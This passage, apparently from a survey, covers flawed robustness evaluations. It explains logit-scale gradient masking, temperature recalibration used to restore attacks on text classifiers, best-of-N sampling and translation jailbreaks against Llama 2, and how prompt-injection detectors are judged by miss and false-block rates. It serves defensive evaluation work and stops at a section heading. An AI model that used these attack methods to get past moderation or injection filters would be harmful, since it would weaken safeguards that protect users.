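Recent work on moderation models relies on the fact that changing the temperature does not change a model's labels. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a language model's instructions. Fitting a temperature roughly halved two detectors' calibration error (the mismatch between confidence and accuracy), but their false positive rates on difficult harmless inputs stayed at 38.25% and 47.02%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) notes that if a safety model labels two paraphrases differently, no temperature will make the labels agree.

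### Vanishing gradients and averaged directions

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, explain how extreme scores disrupt PGD, the iterative attack on images described earlier. Let f(x) be the features that the network computes from an image, and let W_i be the weights that turn those features into the logit of class i. If y is the true class and p_i is the softmax probability of class i, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the features is

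Σ_{i≠y} p_i (W_i − W_y).

Each term points from the true class towards another class. The probabilities act as weights, so the attack concentrates on the classes the network most easily confuses with the true one.

If someone multiplies all the logits by a large number, p_y goes to 1 on every correctly classified image and the other probabilities go to 0. Every term in the gradient that PGD uses then goes to 0.

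If someone shrinks the logits instead, all C probabilities approach 1/C, and the gradient becomes W̄ − W_y, where W̄ is the average of the weight vectors. This direction is the same for every image of class y and at every step of the attack, so it doesn't depend on which class would be easiest to reach from a given image. Wu and colleagues say that the iterative attack then degenerates into a single-step one. With only two classes, averaging does no harm, because there is only one other class to move towards.

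In one test, dividing a trained network's final weights by 10^κ left its clean accuracy unchanged. Accuracy under PGD was lowest near κ = 0, the original network, and rose in both directions. When negative κ stretched the logits, the share of zeros in the gradients approached the network's clean accuracy, as expected if the gradient vanishes only on correctly classified images.

Accuracy under AutoAttack stayed the same at every logit scale. One of AutoAttack's losses, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the gap between the true class's logit and the largest other logit by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so any factor common to all the logits cancels.

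### A remedy for imbalance with a false gain

In the paper that introduced RoBal, Wu and colleagues combined adversarial training with existing methods for helping rare classes, using long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 50. One of these methods, classifier rescaling, divides each class's weights by a power of the number of training images in that class, so the network predicts common classes less often. In the table, S is 1 − R/A.

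| Change after adversarial training | A | R, PGD | R, AutoAttack | S, PGD | S, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.33% | 29.30% | 28.15% | 53.0% | 54.8% |
| Classifier rescaling | 73.84% | 39.05% | 28.23% | 47.1% | 61.8% |
| Classifier normalization | 72.70% | 36.57% | 29.77% | 49.7% | 59.1% |
| Class-dependent bias | 74.25% | 31.95% | 30.45% | 57.0% | 59.0% |

Rescaling raised robust accuracy by almost ten points under PGD, but by less than a tenth of a point under AutoAttack. It did improve accuracy on unaltered images, by 11.5 points, but AutoAttack broke nearly as many additional images. An evaluation that used only PGD would therefore have shown a large gain in robustness from a method that merely corrects for class frequencies.

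Dividing the weights by a power of the class size rebalances the logits but also shrinks them, and the shrinking causes the false gain. The method in the last row instead subtracts from each logit a number that depends on the class size, which shifts the logits without shrinking them. It achieves slightly higher clean accuracy, a much smaller gap between PGD and AutoAttack, and a real gain of 2.3 points under AutoAttack.

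A method can also create this gap during training. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss led to 34.53% accuracy under PGD but 29.01% under AutoAttack. RoBal avoids the problem by using only the angle between features and classifier weights, so their lengths have no effect.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, reports results under both attacks. At an imbalance ratio of 10, adding data augmentation to AT-BSL raised accuracy from 42.04% to 44.19% under PGD and from 39.12% to 40.56% under AutoAttack. The gain under AutoAttack is smaller, but it shows that most of the improvement doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

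### Rescaling the scores of a text classifier

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) give the clearest demonstration for text in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They trained DeBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to classify film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset as positive or negative. They attacked it with BAE, TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words, and with DeepWordBug, which edits characters.

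Two copies of the model, made without retraining, differ from it only in temperature. The overconfident copy gives its predicted label an average probability of 99.98%, and the underconfident copy gives it 50.00007%. All three versions assign every text the same label, so they have the same clean accuracy, 88.96%, and the same adversarial examples. The table shows accuracy under each attack.

| Model and attacker's method | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
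|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Overconfident, standard attack | 37.71% | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Overconfident, recalibrated | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% |
| Overconfident, temperature search | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.90% | 21.06% |
| Underconfident, standard attack | 31.21% | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% |
| Underconfident, recalibrated | 31.52% | 21.89% | 27.58% | 31.52% |
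| Underconfident, temperature search | 31.44% | 17.82% | 20.86% | 21.98% |

Changing one number after training raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.82% to 54.35% and lowered the attack success rate, S, from 80% to 39%. Ordinary adversarial training reached at most 22.36% accuracy in the same experiments.

Raina and colleagues also compared how the attacks rank each review's words by their influence on the score. The average rank correlation between the original model and the overconfident copy was 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For two classes, exact arithmetic would preserve the order of the score changes, so rounding probably changed the rankings.

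The effect also appeared with other models and datasets, though its size varied a lot. With RoBERTa, overconfidence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.01% to 53.63%. Accuracy rose from 31.63% to 84.79% on AG News, a dataset of news articles in four classes, but only from 5.77% to 16.62% on a dataset of tweets in six emotion classes.

### How an attacker recovers the signal

The attacker can undo the rescaling on a private copy of the scores. In the simpler of the two methods that Raina and colleagues tested, the attacker collects the model's logits for some labelled texts and fits the temperature that minimises the average −log P(true class). The attacker then uses the rescaled scores to guide the attack and submits the resulting texts to the unmodified model. Changing the temperature never changes the predicted label, so any text that fools the rescaled version also fools the original.

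Recalibration removed almost all of the overconfident copy's apparent robustness, but it did not help with the underconfident copy, whose average confidence stayed at about 50%. Raina and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has trouble because the right temperature lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1. A rough calculation points to a simpler reason. At an average score of 50.00007%, the logits differ by about three millionths, so the slope of the loss is also tiny. Their 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 would barely move the temperature, which has to fall by a factor of around a million.

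Their other method searches directly for the temperature at which the attack works best. It runs DeepWordBug on validation texts at various temperatures, narrowing the range each time, and picks the temperature that gives the lowest accuracy. This worked for both copies. But it needs many similar queries, which the operator of an online classifier might notice, while recalibration needs only the scores of ordinary texts.

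Calibration with Platt scaling, which fits more parameters than a single temperature, was unstable. On the underconfident copy, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 20.98% to 70.33%, so an evaluator who didn't check the result would have overestimated the model's robustness much more than without calibration.

### Overconfidence by accident

These results can occur without anyone deliberately changing the temperature. Raina and colleagues first noticed the problem when they adapted DDi-AT, an adversarial training method from image recognition, to text. The trained models gave almost every prediction a probability near 100%. Raina and colleagues traced this to gradient normalization, which rescales the gradient to a fixed length before every training step. Training normally slows down as the loss approaches zero, but normalized gradients probably keep pushing the logits apart. Without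 normalization, the DDi-AT model's average confidence was 97%, about the same as after ordinary training.

The table shows accuracy under TextFooler for models trained with normalized gradients. PGD and ASCC are adversarial training methods that perturb the numerical representations of words.

| Training with normalized gradients | Standard attack | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.22% | 18.79% |
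| DDi-AT | 56.54% | 18.36% |
| PGD | 58.02% | 17.73% |
| ASCC | 54.32% | 15.13% |

The model in the first row had no adversarial training but scored 47.22% under the standard attack, more than twice the 22.36% that the best ordinary adversarial training reached without normalized gradients. A researcher who compared DDi-AT with a baseline trained in the usual way would have credited the defence with a gain of almost 39 points.

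### What remained as a real gain

Some defences kept their gains after recalibration. Training on texts altered by DeepWordBug, without normalized gradients, gave 37.43% accuracy against that attack before recalibration and 37.45% after, compared with about 20% for the undefended model. The gain against TextFooler, which was not used in training, also held after recalibration but was less than five percentage points.

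Part of an apparent gain in robustness can also be real. When Raina and colleagues increased the attack steps in DDi-AT's training from three to five, accuracy under PWWS was 55.53% before recalibration and 31.08% after. The undefended model scored 20.42%, so about 11 of the apparent 35 points were real.

They also proposed their own defence, which is to train at a high temperature. If the softmax divides the logits by 200 during training, the network has to push them further apart to lower its loss, and an attack may then need larger changes to cross the boundary. All the figures below were measured after recalibration, so ordinary overconfidence should not explain the differences.

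| Training temperature | Clean | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.56% | 32.40% | 18.79% | 21.36% | 21.11% |
| 200 | 87.55% | 35.83% | 26.83% | 31.49% | 35.18% |

These gains are worthwhile, but they are much smaller than the false ones and don't appear in every experiment. On the emotion dataset, a training temperature of 20 added less than one point to accuracy under TextFooler. On the full AG News dataset, it lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46% to 23.50%, although it helped with only 10,000 training articles.

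### Whether hiding the scores counts as a defence

A developer could object that real attackers seldom see logits. If an online filter returns only "spam, 100%", the spammer can't recover the lost digits needed to recalibrate the score.

Raina and colleagues also tried a transfer attack, in which they used the original DeBERTa model to find altered texts and then submitted them to the overconfident DDi-AT model. With TextFooler, DDi-AT's accuracy was 52.47%, only slightly below the 56.54% under a direct attack and far above the 18.36% after recalibration. An attacker who could only transfer texts from the original model would therefore have been much less successful than one who could recalibrate DDi-AT.

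But an operator can get the same protection from any classifier by returning only the label. Crediting the training method is misleading, because the protection comes from limiting what the operator reveals. It also disappears if someone leaks the model or finds a better attack that needs only labels. An evaluator could reasonably report 56.54% against attackers who see rounded scores and use TextFooler, provided the evaluator states both conditions in the threat model.

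### More recent cases

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) report a similar result in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*. They trained image classifiers at various temperatures and attacked them at T = 1. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, raising the training temperature from 1 to 10 increased accuracy under PGD from 0% to 89.07%. Under C&W, which usually uses differences between logits, accuracy rose only from 31.69% to 31.89%.

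They present the result under PGD as a surprising gain in robustness, and argue that attacking at T = 1 leaves the gradients at full strength. This seems to be a mistake. A network that learned to make its logits large enough for a temperature of 10 will be very overconfident when they are no longer divided by 10, and this overconfidence makes the gradients vanish. The C&W results also show that the network's robust accuracy is at most about 32%, and it may be lower, since PGD was clearly the stronger attack on the ordinary network.

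*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) reports a similar discrepancy for the defence it proposes. Masking parts of the image made a network highly resistant to attacks that follow the cross-entropy gradient, but its accuracy was close to zero under an attack using the DLR loss. The paper treats this as a remaining weakness and adds a penalty on the spread of the logits, which restores some robustness to the DLR attack but loses some robustness to the others.

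Masking can also occur without any defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. Standard attacks on their three convolutional networks failed on some images even with no limit on the perturbation. Such failures can't be real robustness, because an unlimited attacker can replace an empty bubble with a full one. Mahmood and colleagues traced the problem to numerical instability, which made the computed gradients zero. The DLR loss needs a third logit, so they adapted it to two classes, and their attacks then worked.

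Moderation models based on large language models are often overconfident too. *Safety-Flag* (2026) fitted temperatures of 5.7 to 8.1 to four such models, where 1 would mean no correction was needed. Temperatures this high are a good reason to repeat an attack after recalibration, but they don't show that the original scores would make an attack fail. The original DeBERTa model was also somewhat overconfident, with 97% average confidence and 89% accuracy, and recalibration made practically no difference to its results.

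### Training a model to weaken its own attack

Adversarial training can also mask gradients without making the scores extreme. The usual culprit is training against a single-step attack, which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It requires much less computation than PGD, but it works well only if the loss keeps rising in the direction of the gradient all the way to x′.

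Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that the objective in single-step adversarial training has at least two kinds of perfect solution. One is a network that withstands every permitted perturbation. The other, which they call a degenerate global minimum, is a network whose loss curves so sharply around each image that the gradient doesn't point towards a damaging perturbation. The single-step attack then produces harmless perturbations, so the training loss is low even though stronger attacks still succeed.

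They found the second kind in an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet with a single-step attack that targets the least likely class. The table compares the network's error rate with that of the same architecture after ordinary training.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Single step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Single step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
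| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then single step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The defence looks almost perfect against the attack used in training, but perturbations computed on a different network do more damage than those computed on the network itself, which shouldn't happen if its own gradient is informative. Starting with a small random step raises the error from 26.6% to 64.8%, because it moves the image out of the sharply curved region before the attack computes the gradient. For this network, the random step helped the attack more than an extra gradient step did.

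The defended network's gradients had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network, so a check for gradients near zero would have missed the problem. Single-step perturbations computed on the defended network were also less effective against other networks, which supports the view that training had weakened the attack itself.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed taking some of the training perturbations from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the model being trained can't influence. This improved accuracy against transferred attacks, but the trained networks remained vulnerable to the randomized attack when it used their own gradients. When the random step was included in training, an MNIST network classified over 90% of images correctly under the randomized attack, but only 18% under 20-step PGD.

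The failure still occurs with newer networks and can begin abruptly as the budget grows. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at ε = 4/255 had 61.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. At 8/255, this accuracy was 0.00%, although the clean accuracy of 84.89% was the highest of the four methods compared. The best of the other three methods, which all modify the single-step attack, reached 42.43% under AutoAttack.

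### An ensemble that reveals only vote counts

A result by Xue and Roshan (2024), in *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks*, is harder to interpret. They built text classifiers from sign-activation networks, whose units output only +1 or −1. These networks have no useful gradient, so they trained them by changing a few weights at a time and keeping the changes that reduced the number of errors. They classified each text by a vote of eight networks.

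TextFooler needs probabilities, so Xue and Roshan used each class's share of the eight votes. This score has only nine possible values. If all eight networks vote "positive", the score stays at 100% even after an edit that brings every network close to changing its vote.

The table shows accuracy on IMDB film reviews and AG News. The models in the first two rows take the average of a text's word vectors as input, while the convolutional networks process the words in order.

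| Ensemble of eight | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign activation | 82% | 51% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary activation | 85% | 0% | 99% | 51.4% |
| Convolutional, sign activation, averaging | 84.9% | 0.2% | 85.7% | 5.7% |
| Convolutional, sign activation, summing | 80.7% | 67.9% | 84.3% | 66.7% |

Xue and Roshan attribute the large difference between the first two rows to the vote-based probabilities being "not useful enough" for TextFooler to mount an effective attack, which is effectively a description of masking. If that is the whole reason, the result concerns the score and may show little about how easily edits can change the label.

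The ensemble in the third row complicates this explanation. It also consists of eight sign-activation networks, yet TextFooler broke it almost completely, so a coarse score does not by itself stop the attack. The ensemble in the last row differs only in that it sums the positive features found across a text instead of averaging all of them. Summing could make the labels harder to change. It could also make the networks agree more often, so that edits change the vote count less. Accuracy under TextFooler can't distinguish between these two explanations.

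Recalibration can't settle the matter either, because rescaling nine possible values still leaves nine. An evaluator could instead give the attack the number each network computes just before taking the sign that becomes its vote, which would show progress even when no vote changes. The evaluator could also test the ensembles on adversarial texts made against the ordinary networks, or run an attack that needs only labels. Xue and Roshan mention that nobody has won a public challenge to break their image models, but this is weak evidence without knowing how many people tried. Their results support the claim that TextFooler does badly with these vote counts. Their hope for "fool proof" models depends on how the ensembles perform against attacks that don't use the counts.

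## Attack success rates near 100% that do not show a successful attack

An attack success rate near 100% is little evidence of a strong attack if random edits would have flipped the predicted labels just as often. It also may not mean that the classifier is weak, because if the edits changed what the texts mean, the classifier may have been right to change its answers.

### Classifiers that guess

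Suppose a spam filter flips a coin for every message it receives, including every altered version of the same message. It gets half of a test set right. An attacker takes those messages and submits altered versions of each until one gets the wrong label. With up to k versions, the attack succeeds with probability

1 − 0.5^k,

which is 50% for one version, 87.5% for three and 99.9% for ten. The edits can be completely random. If there were ten equally likely labels instead of two, a single version would already succeed 90% of the time.

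Leaving out the messages that the filter misclassified before the attack doesn't help. Evaluators do this to separate a lack of robustness from a lack of ability, but the filter classified the remaining messages correctly only by chance. The attack then makes it guess again on each one up to ten times.

A more realistic filter knows some answers and guesses the others. Suppose that the two classes are equally common, and that the filter labels a share g of the messages correctly whatever the edits and guesses on the rest. Its clean accuracy is A = g + (1 − g)/2, so g = 2A − 1, and lucky guesses account for A − g = 1 − A of all messages. As a share of the correctly classified messages this is (1 − A)/A, so

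S = ((1 − A)/A)(1 − 0.5^k).

| Clean accuracy | S after one try | S after ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| 60% | 33.3% | 66.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 99.9% |

At 60% clean accuracy, the attack success rate reaches 67% even though the attack never changes an answer that the filter got right without guessing. A defence that raised clean accuracy to 80% would cut the rate to 25% without making those answers any harder to change.

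An ordinary neural classifier always gives the same text the same label, so it is not literally random. Similar texts also tend to get the same label, so ten altered versions are not ten independent guesses. But attacks on text often try far more than ten versions. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, tested eight attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation. TextFooler, the word-substitution attack, averaged 62 queries for a sentence and 793 for a news article. If each query had an independent 1% chance of producing an error, that many queries would give success rates of 46% for the sentence and 99.97% for the article.

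The weakest classifier tested was a small recurrent network trained to recognise propaganda in single sentences. Its F-score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.49. About 29% of the sentences contain propaganda, so always answering "propaganda" would score about 0.45. BERT-ATTACK, which uses a language model to propose replacement words, changed the network's answer on 94% of the propaganda sentences it had recognised, compared with 79% for a BERT classifier with an F-score of 0.64. The weaker network probably got a larger share of its correct answers by luck, so part of the difference may not be due to robustness.

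A classifier that random edits can flip is too unreliable to use as a filter, but clean accuracy near 50% on balanced data already shows this. The attack success rate against such a classifier can't show that one attack is better than another, because every attack with enough tries will score close to 100%.

### Asking a generative model many times

Generative models usually sample each word from a probability distribution, so they give different responses to the same request. An evaluator who counts a request as a success if any of K responses is harmful will get a higher attack success rate just by increasing K. If each response is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one harmful response is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

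Chouldechova and colleagues compared the success rate of a single response with the share of requests that get at least one success in 49 responses. They sent 100 harmful requests from the MaliciousInstruct dataset to the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They collected 49 responses to each request at each of 49 decoding settings, which control how the model draws its words, for a total of 240,100 responses per model. For the larger model, the average success rate of a single response stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success was much higher at the more random settings and rose with temperature.

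A higher temperature can raise the best-of-49 rate without changing the average single-response rate, because it spreads the successes over more requests. If a model always complies with 20 of the 100 requests and never with the other 80, both rates are 20%. If it instead complies with each request 20% of the time, the single-response rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is 99.998%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this change. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but fewer had almost no chance of success.

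They ran this experiment to re-examine the published comparison mentioned earlier, which reported success rates of 89% for varying the decoding settings and 31% for a suffix attack. The first rate was based on the best of 392 responses, and the second on a single response. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than simple repetition. An earlier study had compared 17 jailbreak methods, each with about 50 tries per request. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the best method succeeded on 88% of requests, and most of the others on less than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each without a jailbreak, at a temperature of 2, and succeeded on 83%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is not exact,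 but the result makes it hard to claim that most of those jailbreaks achieved anything.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to the same Llama 2 model. The success rate was zero with one response per request. With 100 responses per request at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, it was 100% according to keyword matching, which counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 50% according to a language model that also rated how specific and convincing the answers were. Some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

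The gap arises partly because each extra try also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless responses as harmful, a model that never gives a harmful response will still appear to fail on 87% of requests after 100 tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with thousands of human labels and found that false positives disproportionately benefited Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly and randomly altered versions of a request. The paper recommends multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right.

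False positives don't explain all high attack success rates. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people graded 400 responses that a judge had counted as harmful. After correction for the judge's false positives, repeated sampling was still far more effective than a single response. It was also often less affected by false positives, because most successful runs contained several harmful responses. If half of a judge's positive verdicts are wrong and its errors are independent, a run with one positive verdict has a 50% chance of being a real success, while a run with five has a 97% chance. The correction therefore matters most for attacks that need thousands of tries to produce a single positive.

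A high best-of-many rate supports the conclusion that someone who can keep asking will probably get a harmful answer. Nguyen and colleagues are right to treat this as a safety concern, since a test that stopped at one refusal would have missed it. To attribute the success to the jailbreak, an evaluator has to show that it has a higher success rate than plain requests given the same number of attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) suggests another way to discount luck: evaluating each successful prompt again. The success rate can drop sharply as the number of evaluations rises from one to ten, because prompts that worked once by chance no longer count.

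### When any edit gives the attacker the right label

A classifier can also label unaltered texts accurately and still be defeated by any edit. This happens if it gives unusual text a default label, as in the earlier example where a suffix triggered the "spam" label, except that here the default is the label the attacker wants.

Suppose a filter labels a message "ham" whenever it ends in a string of random characters. An evaluator interested in spammers attacks 1,000 correctly classified messages, 950 of them spam. As with the earlier filter, the attack success rate is just a class share, here the 95% of messages that are spam.

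The evaluator can test whether the optimisation contributed to the 95% success rate by comparing it with the rate for random suffixes of the same length, given the same number of tries. This comparison is needed even if the evaluator spent hours optimising each suffix, because a high success rate alone doesn't show that the optimisation worked. The numbers below are invented.

| Filter | Optimised suffix | Random suffix |
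|---|---|---|
| Answers "ham" to any suffix | 95% | 95% |
| Confused by many suffixes | 95% | 60% |
| Confused only by well-chosen suffixes | 95% | 4% |

The optimisation contributed nothing against the filter in the first row and may have contributed up to 35 points against the one in the second. Only the third result is good evidence of a strong attack.

Przybyła and colleagues' results probably include a case of this. One of their attacks, SCPN, rewrites the whole text with a paraphrasing model and submits about ten paraphrases without using the classifier's scores. They tested it on a BERT classifier that labels Twitter threads as rumours or credible reports. SCPN changed the label of 90% of the rumours that the classifier had correctly flagged, but of only 38% of all threads.

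Flagged threads account for about 30 of those 38 points if the classifier flags about a third of the threads, roughly the share of rumours in the data, and if wrongly flagged threads flip as often as correctly flagged ones. On those assumptions, roughly one in eight of the threads that the classifier had labelled credible also flipped. The paraphrases therefore seem to push almost everything towards "credible". But they kept only about a tenth of the original characters, so they were not harmless edits.

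By success rate alone, this blind paraphraser would count as a better attack on flagged rumours than TextFooler, which reached 70% using the classifier's scores. But the paraphraser's rate shows only that the classifier tends to answer "credible" when a thread is badly mangled. This is a real weakness in a moderation system, and arguably a worse one than a flaw that takes skill to exploit, provided the mangled text still spreads the rumour.

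### Edits that change the correct answer

If an attack turns "claim your free prize" into "collect your free newspaper", the message may no longer be spam. If so, a filter that lets it through is right, but the evaluation counts the attack as a success because the message is still labelled as spam.

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, estimated how often altered texts lose their meaning. They attacked RoBERTa classifiers on 1,000 texts from each of four datasets, using TextFooler and a stricter variant of it. For each combination of attack and dataset, five people with native or near-native English compared up to 100 successful examples with the originals. They rated their agreement that the two texts had a similar meaning from 1 to 4, and an average of at least 2.5 counted as similar. Herel and colleagues then recalculated the success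 rate using only the examples that counted as similar.

The table shows results for TextFooler with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a common tool for checking whether an edit preserves meaning. The number of similar pairs is calculated from the two rates.

| Dataset | Reported success rate | Similar pairs out of 100 | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 27 | 20.4% |
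| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 39 | 27.0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 96.4% | 43 | 41.5% |
| Yelp business reviews | 90.5% | 8 | 7.2% |

Herel and colleagues conclude that up to 70% of the examples should be discarded, but the figures in the table imply between 57% and 92% for this attack. TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes also produced the 80% success rate against Raina and colleagues' original DeBERTa model, and many of those successes are probably invalid too.

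Herel and colleagues blame the way USE is trained. It learns partly by predicting which sentences occur together, and opposites occur in similar contexts. USE gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90, slightly higher than the 0.89 for "good" and "tasty". Replacing a word with its opposite is about the most effective way to flip a sentiment classifier's prediction, and the similarity check allows it. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) found a similar problem in attacks that take replacements from a language model, because a word can fit the context without preserving the meaning.

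The corrected rates may be too low. The raters judged whether the altered text kept a similar meaning, which is a stricter test than whether it kept the same correct label. A long restaurant review can lose several details and still be obviously negative. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested labels directly, with a different attack on long film reviews, and found that people classified the altered reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals. Raters also disagree about unaltered text. In *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021), human raters judged only 87% of the original sentences valid, so the share of altered sentences judged invalid is hard to interpret without the same figure for the originals.

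*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) uses a better design for this purpose, comparing how accurately people classify the original and altered texts. But an altered text that keeps its label and loses its meaning is still a failure for someone trying to spread a particular message, so both tests are useful.

A corrected success rate, which counts only valid adversarial examples, is best read as a lower bound on the classifier's weakness. An attack normally stops at the first edit that flips the label. If that edit is invalid, the attack might have found a valid one by continuing. When Herel and colleagues replaced USE with their own similarity check, TextFooler's reported success rate on Yelp fell slightly, from 90.5% to 87.4%, but the corrected rate rose from 7.2% to 36.7%. The classifier therefore had many more valid adversarial examples than the first attack had found.

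It may be hard for any attacker to preserve meaning much better than the algorithms do. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) asked people to write word substitutions under strict rules. They were no better than the algorithms at preserving meaning or flipping labels, though they needed far fewer queries.

Jailbreak evaluations can be misleading in the same way if an attack changes the task. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases by keyword matching but in 2.7% by the stricter evaluator. They read the final responses from Vicuna, one of the three models, and found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. The high rate shows that the models didn't refuse, but most of these responses gave an attacker nothing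 useful.

### Scoring success and similarity together

Przybyła and colleagues built BODEGA, the benchmark behind their experiments, to give less credit to attacks that destroy the text. Instead of requiring a minimum similarity and then counting successes, it multiplies three numbers for each text:

score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's label changed and 0 if it didn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, and ranges from 0 to 1. Character similarity is

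1 − d/max(|a|, |b|),

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two texts and d is the smallest number of characters that someone must add, remove or replace to turn one into the other. Changing one character in an 80-character message gives 0.99. The attack's overall score is the average over all texts, including those it failed on.

The table shows four attacks on the BERT rumour classifier, run only on rumours that the classifier had correctly flagged. DeepWordBug is the attack that edits individual characters.

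| Attack | Success rate | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | 90% | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| TextFooler | 70% | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 69% | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| DeepWordBug | 56% | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.39 |

The score reverses the order of SCPN and DeepWordBug. The contrast is even greater on news articles. On average across four classifiers, SCPN changed 82% of decisions and scored 0.00, while BERT-ATTACK changed 90% and scored 0.56.

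Multiplying the three components into a single score makes attacks easy to rank, but the score is hard to interpret by itself. A score of 0.3 could come from near-perfect edits to 30% of the texts or from poor edits to all of them, which are very different outcomes for the classifier's operator. Przybyła and colleagues therefore also report each component separately. The character term also penalises good paraphrases, which can keep the meaning while changing most of the characters.

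Similarity doesn't guarantee that the correct label stays the same. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring examples for each of their four tasks, all produced by BERT-ATTACK against the recurrent network. In 14 of these 80 examples, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight were rumours, five were fact-checking claims, one was a news article and none were propaganda sentences. In one fact-checking example, the attack changed "an American 1986 film" to "an American 1987 film". Only one character differs, but the claim is now false, so a fact-checking model that changes its answer is correct.

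These were the best-scoring examples, so the share of invalid ones among all successes is probably higher. That share also depends heavily on the task. Most edits to news articles affected only a few unimportant sentences, and the rest of the article still carried the message. For long articles, a high success rate with high similarity is therefore fairly good evidence of a real weakness, but for short factual claims a person needs to check the labels first.

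## Detectors and filters tested only on attacks

Some defences are classifiers. A prompt-injection detector checks emails, web pages and other text before they reach a language model, and blocks any that seem to contain planted instructions. A moderation model blocks harmful messages, and a refusal filter makes a chatbot decline requests that look dangerous. If the only test is to count how many known attacks get past the filter, one that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero.

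A test set that contains only attacks is the extreme case of label imbalance. Let π be the share of attacks in the test set, m the share of attacks that the filter passes, and b the share of benign inputs that it blocks. The filter's accuracy is

π(1 − m) + (1 − π)(1 − b).

When π is 1, the second term vanishes, so b has no effect on the result. Conversely, if the test set has only benign inputs, a filter that blocks nothing gets a perfect score. An evaluator therefore has to report both m and b.

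### Filters that block at random

A useful comparison for any pair of m and b is a filter that ignores its input and blocks with a fixed probability p. It blocks a share p of the benign inputs and passes a share 1 − p of the attacks, so

m + b = (1 − p) + p = 1.

This filter passes half of the attacks at p = 50% and only 5% at p = 95%, so someone who tested it only on attacks would see a tenfold improvement. On a graph of m against b, these trivial filters form a straight line from the filter that passes everything to the one that blocks everything. A filter is more likely to block an attack than a benign input only if m + b is below 1.

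Real detectors can do worse than blocking inputs at random. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, asked a Llama 2 chat model to act as a prompt-injection detector. It passed 68.9% of the attacks and blocked 39.0% of ordinary benign texts. Blocking 39% of all inputs at random would have stopped about 39% of the attacks, while the model stopped only 31.1%.

### Benign texts with suspicious words

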